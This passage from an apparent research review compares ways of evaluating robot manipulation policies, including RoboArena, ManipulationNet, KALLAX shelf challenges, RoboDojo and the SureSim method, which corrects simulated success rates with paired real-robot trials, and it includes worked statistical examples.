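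The high correlations do not show which method is better, because each study used its own policies, tasks and real tests. RoboWorld's 0.989 compares overall averages for eight policies, while SimFoundry's 0.911 averages separate results for seven tasks, which is a harder test. Of the studies here, only PolaRiS compares a rebuilt scene, a video model and a hand-designed suite against the same real trials. The rebuilt scenes did best, but PolaRiS used an older video model than RoboWorld's and did not include a simulator whose scenes people had carefully matched to the real ones, such as REALM.

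## When is a real-robot test needed, and how can it be combined with simulation?

Developers need real trials to find out how often a policy will succeed on a physical robot, whether it moves safely, and which of two similar policies is better. Simulators can often identify much weaker policies, but they are unreliable for all three of these purposes. Because real trials are slow, several groups have built schemes for sharing them between laboratories, and one group has combined a few real trials with many simulated ones.

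### What real trials add and what they cost

Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) argue in *ManipulationNet* that physics engines simplify contact and that simulated sensors lack the noise, drift and calibration errors of real ones. Wear also changes how a robot behaves over time, and Tobin and colleagues listed it among the things simulators leave out. Real scenes can also contain surprises, such as the support that came loose in the sponge-wiping test.

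Real trials also reveal dangerous movements. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran ten policies on real robots and saw jittery motion, repeated useless actions and unstable contact. One policy, DM0, moved so erratically that operators had to watch it closely and be ready to intervene, whereas in a simulator the same movements would only have lowered its score.

The time and money needed for a real-robot test depend on the robot and the task. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues, 2026), one person took three days to run about 150 trials with a four-legged robot opening doors and drawers. The blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a household robot competition that drew about 60 teams to its simulated stage but tested only three of them on a real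 robot. That robot cost $25,000, which the post's writer now considers too expensive for most entrants.

Real-robot tests are also hard to repeat in another laboratory. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that lighting and layouts are difficult to reproduce and that robots of the same model leave the factory with slight differences. Even on one robot, two attempts from the same starting position can end differently.

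### What 14 successes in 20 trials show

Suppose a policy puts a mug in a drawer in 14 of 20 real trials. Its measured success rate is 70%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 50% to 90%.

That interval is only approximate with so few trials. An exact interval excludes true success rates that would make the observed result unlikely. The chance of 14 or more successes is 2.5% if the true rate is 45.7%, and the chance of 14 or fewer is also 2.5% if the true rate is 88.1%. The exact interval is therefore about 46% to 88%, so the policy might fail more than half the time or only about one time in eight.

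Comparing two policies is even harder. If a second policy succeeds in 10 of its own 20 trials, the measured gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 30. Even for a single policy with a 70% success rate, reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 trials.

Like a benchmark score, the interval applies only to the situations tested, so 20 trials with one mug on one counter measure performance only with that mug and counter.

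### RoboArena's blind comparisons

RoboArena lets evaluators choose their own scenes and tasks. Atreya and colleagues set it up at seven universities that already had the same type of robot arm, the one used to record the DROID data. A test runs as follows:

1. A central server picks two policies at random without telling the evaluator which they are.
2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
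3. The robot runs both policies, one after the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, states which one was better and explains why.

The policies run on remote servers, so a company can enter a policy without releasing it. Anyone who runs a comparison earns a credit towards having their own policy tested.

To turn these preferences into a ranking, the standard Bradley-Terry model gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

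P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B)).

This treats all comparisons as if they took place under the same conditions. But if a task is far too hard for both policies, comparing them on it gives little evidence about which is better, so Atreya and colleagues added terms for task difficulty and for policies that suit some tasks better than others.

RoboArena tested its scheme with seven policies and 612 pairwise comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluator also ran the other five policies on the same task, making 4,284 attempts. The average progress scores from these attempts gave the reference ranking. Rankings from the pairwise comparisons matched it much better than rankings from a conventional real-robot test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. However, the pairwise method had an advantage because its comparisons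 came from the same scenes as the reference ranking. This is good evidence that a few fixed tasks can misrank general-purpose policies, but weaker evidence about how well RoboArena would predict performance elsewhere.

The scheme had grown to 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts by 17 July 2026, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026). Scores at the top of the leaderboard can be close. In June 2026, Spirit v1.6 led NVIDIA's policy by 1,924 points to 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 43-point lead means winning about 56% of comparisons. It would take about 250 direct comparisons to reduce the margin of error to the size of that edge over 50%.

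An open network also has to rely on its evaluators. The leaderboard blog post reports that some teams volunteered to assess policies but often left assigned evaluations unfinished, and that RoboArena now marks policies with few results. Unfinished tests can bias the results if people abandon those going badly for a policy they favour. If a policy won 50 of 100 comparisons but 20 of its losses went missing, its win rate would appear to be 62.5%, a gain of about 89 Elo points. Blind testing makes it harder to favour a policy this way, but Atreya and colleagues did not study deliberate manipulation.

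RoboArena is also a poor tool for explaining failures. Because the scene and task change between comparisons, it cannot easily isolate the effect of moving the camera, as a perturbation test can.

### ManipulationNet's standard kits

ManipulationNet, published in March 2026, lets groups test any robot on the same objects. Its organisers distribute standard kits with setup instructions, and each group runs the test in its own laboratory. It therefore compares whole systems, including the arm, gripper and cameras, whereas RoboArena compares policies on one type of robot.

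Much of the design is meant to stop groups from reporting only their best trials. Each group has a limited number of trials, and the software registers each one as soon as it starts. To prove that the video is new, the group must show a one-time code to an independent camera. At random moments during the trial, the server requests the hash of a video frame, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A committee then checks the video against these hashes and scores the trial.

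The tasks form two tracks. The physical track includes inserting pegs, routing cables and clearing clutter. The peg test uses five shapes and four gap sizes, from 3 millimetres down to 0.02, so a failure shows roughly the limit of the robot's precision. The reasoning track uses easy movements and harder instructions, such as building a block structure from a photograph that hides some of the supports.

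Chen and colleagues report only preliminary results, each from a method built for one task. These results show that groups can carry out the tests, but not yet how general-purpose policies would rank. Another weakness is that groups can practise on the kits, as they can on any fixed set of objects.

### Shelves drawn at test time

In 2026, Gläßer and colleagues proposed "stochastic challenges" as a possible answer to this problem. A random generator draws a complete scene just before the test. Two laboratories can use different scenes, as long as they come from the same generator.

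The first benchmark uses IKEA's 12-compartment KALLAX shelf. The generator leaves six compartments empty and fills the others from a pool of up to 82 inserts, such as doors and drawers. It can also hide objects for the robot to find. Each scene has a seed number, which any laboratory can use to rebuild it.

The uncertainty in a robot's average score depends on how many shelves it meets as well as how many attempts it makes:

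variance = (σ² + B/J) / K.

Here K is the number of shelves, J is the number of attempts at each door, σ² measures how much the robot's true success rate varies between shelves, and B is the chance variation from trying every door on a shelf once. Suppose each shelf has five doors, σ is 0.2 and B is 0.05. Ten attempts at each door on six shelves give a standard error of 8.7 points. One attempt at each door on 60 shelves takes the same 300 attempts and gives a standard error of 3.9 points, but it requires building 54 more shelves.

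Gläßer and colleagues compared a Spot robot in one laboratory with a Stretch robot in another, in 568 trials on six to eight shelves per robot and task. A trial counted as a success if the robot opened the door or drawer by at least 10 centimetres.

| Task | Spot | Stretch | Measured gap | Smallest gap the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | 71.1% | 18.0% | 53.1 points | 33.3 points |
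| Drawers | 87.9% | 63.5% | 24.4 points | 23.2 points |

The test could separate the two robots, but only because their results differed so much. Halving the detectable gap would take about four times as many shelves. Testing both robots on the same shelves for half of the comparison would lower the detectable gap to 25.6 points for doors and 18.3 for drawers, because a difficult shelf would then affect both robots. Small samples could be very misleading. On one subset of shelves, Spot opened 65.0% of drawers, while on another, Stretch opened 70.7%.

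The same researcher rebuilt the shared scenes in both laboratories, so the study does not show how much results would vary if separate teams rebuilt them. The generator covers only what its designers included, so a robot that does well has shown only that it can handle KALLAX shelves.

### RoboDojo's two rankings

RoboDojo, released in July 2026, has 42 simulated tasks and 18 real ones. The simulated tasks test generalisation, memory, precision, long sequences and unfamiliar instructions. The real tasks, six for each of three types of two-armed robot, include inserting a charger, hanging mugs and packing a backpack.

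The real tests use a standard rig with fixed lights, cameras and robot positions. Before each trial, an operator lines up the objects with a saved image of the starting layout. Each policy gets ten trials per task, and three people score each recording without knowing which policy it shows. For π0.5, all 180 trials took 202 minutes, including resets. When Chen and colleagues repeated the whole test three times for three policies, the overall success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points. Results for single tasks varied much more, as expected with ten trials.

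On real robots, the best policy, π0.5, succeeded 12.8% of the time, while human operators completed every task. In simulation, the best policy succeeded 8.8% of the time and human experts 76%. The lower human success rate in simulation suggests that the simulated tasks or their virtual-reality controls are difficult in ways that the real ones are not.

The table shows the ten policies that took both parts, with average scores out of 100 that include partial credit.

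| Policy | Simulated score | Simulated rank | Real score | Real rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 11.4 | 1 | 22.9 | 1 |
| X-VLA | 10.1 | 2 | 7.6 | 5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 6.9 | 3 | 7.9 | 4 |
| StarVLA-α | 6.4 | 4 | 4.1 | 8 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 5.8 | 5 | 9.0 | 3 |
| π0 | 3.5 | 6 | 5.8 | 7 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 2.9 | 7 | 5.9 | 6 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 2.5 | 8 | 12.0 | 2 |
| DM0 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.0 | 10 |
| Spirit v1.5 | 0.2 | 10 | 1.6 | 9 |

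The simulation and real-robot rankings agree only partly, with a rank correlation of 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. π0.5 came first in both and the same two policies came last, but InternVLA-A1 rose from eighth in simulation to second on real robots. Eleven of its 13 real-robot successes came from two tasks on the same robot, stacking bowls and standing up bottles.

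This is weak evidence about the simulator itself, because Chen and colleagues did not match the simulated tasks to the real ones and trained each policy separately for the two parts. The results do show that ranking high on a broad simulated leaderboard does not guarantee ranking high on a different set of real tasks.

### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

A developer who has a matching simulator can use real trials to correct its scores. Badithela and colleagues call their method SureSim. Its simplest version needs two sets of results. For n scenes, the developer runs the policy both on the real robot and in a simulated copy, which gives a real result Yᵢ and a simulated result fᵢ. For N further scenes, the developer runs only the simulator. The estimated real success rate is

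estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ),

where the first sum covers the N further scenes and the second covers the n paired ones. The first part is the average simulated result, and the second corrects it by the average difference between reality and simulation.

Suppose the policy succeeds in 60% of 1,000 simulated episodes. On 20 paired scenes, it succeeds 14 times on the real robot and 11 times in simulation. On these scenes, the real success rate is 15 points higher (3/20), so the estimated real success rate overall is 60% + 15 points = 75%.

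The gain depends on whether the simulator gets individual scenes right. The variance of the estimate is approximately

Var(Y − f)/n + Var(f)/N.

More simulated episodes shrink only the second term. The table shows two ways in which 14 real and 11 simulated successes could arise.

| Method | Scenes where only the real robot succeeded | Scenes where only the simulation succeeded | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
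| 20 real trials alone | Not applicable | Not applicable | ±20 points |
| Combined, good pairing | 3 | 0 | ±16 points |
| Combined, poor pairing | 6 | 3 | ±29 points |

If paired real and simulated results are only weakly correlated, adding the 1,000 simulated episodes makes the estimate worse than using the 20 real trials alone, because the correction term adds the simulator's errors to the chance variation of the real trials. When real and simulated results vary by similar amounts, the method helps only if the correlation between paired results exceeds about 0.5.

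Badithela and colleagues tested a slightly more efficient version, which also includes the paired scenes in the simulated average. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. To improve the pairing, they used the same random seed in simulation and the real world, and averaged each simulated result over many slightly different starting positions.

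One policy, trained only to put a tomato on a plate, was tested on the other objects. Its paired real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 paired objects and 700 more in simulation, the 90% interval was 14% narrower than with real trials alone. Adding simulation saved more than 25% of the real trials otherwise needed for an interval that narrow. For π0, with a correlation of 0.59, the saving was more than 20%.

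Without π0's hardest starting position, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. π0 did well on most objects from the other positions, and the simulator could not predict the few remaining differences.

SureSim's guarantee also requires the paired scenes and the extra simulated ones to come from the same distribution. In the experiments, the extra objects came from RoboCasa's library and were filtered to resemble the real ones, so the distributions matched only approximately. The method corrects for simulator errors but not for kinds of kitchen missing from both sets.

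### A filter or the only trusted measure?

One view is that developers should use simulation to discard weak policies and reserve real trials for the rest. NVIDIA supports using RoboLab this way, and reports that RoboLab's simulated rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's real-robot rankings. In the household robot competition described in the blog post, the same entry won both the simulated and real stages, although only three entries reached the real stage.

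Testing all ten policies in RoboDojo on real robots would take about 34 hours at π0.5's pace. Testing only the five that did best in simulation would halve that time and still find the best policy on real robots, but it would miss InternVLA-A1, which came second.

Chen and colleagues, who developed ManipulationNet, take the opposite view, arguing that simulation is too unrealistic to be a trusted measure of real ability and often overestimates it. The evidence supports their distrust of simulated success rates more than their claim that simulation often overestimates ability. The SO-101 Bench simulator overestimated every policy, but on its harder tasks SimFoundry greatly underestimated policies trained on real data. Real-robot tests can mislead too, as RoboArena's comparison with a 17-task test showed.

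Simulation is a reasonable way to screen policies if the cut-off is generous and the simulator has already ranked similar policies correctly on similar tasks. Real trials should decide between the remaining policies and provide any success rate or safety record that people will rely on. Pairing the first real trials with matching simulated ones also shows whether SureSim is worth using. If the differences between real and simulated results vary more than the real results do, extra simulated episodes will not make the estimate more precise, and the remaining effort should go into real trials.
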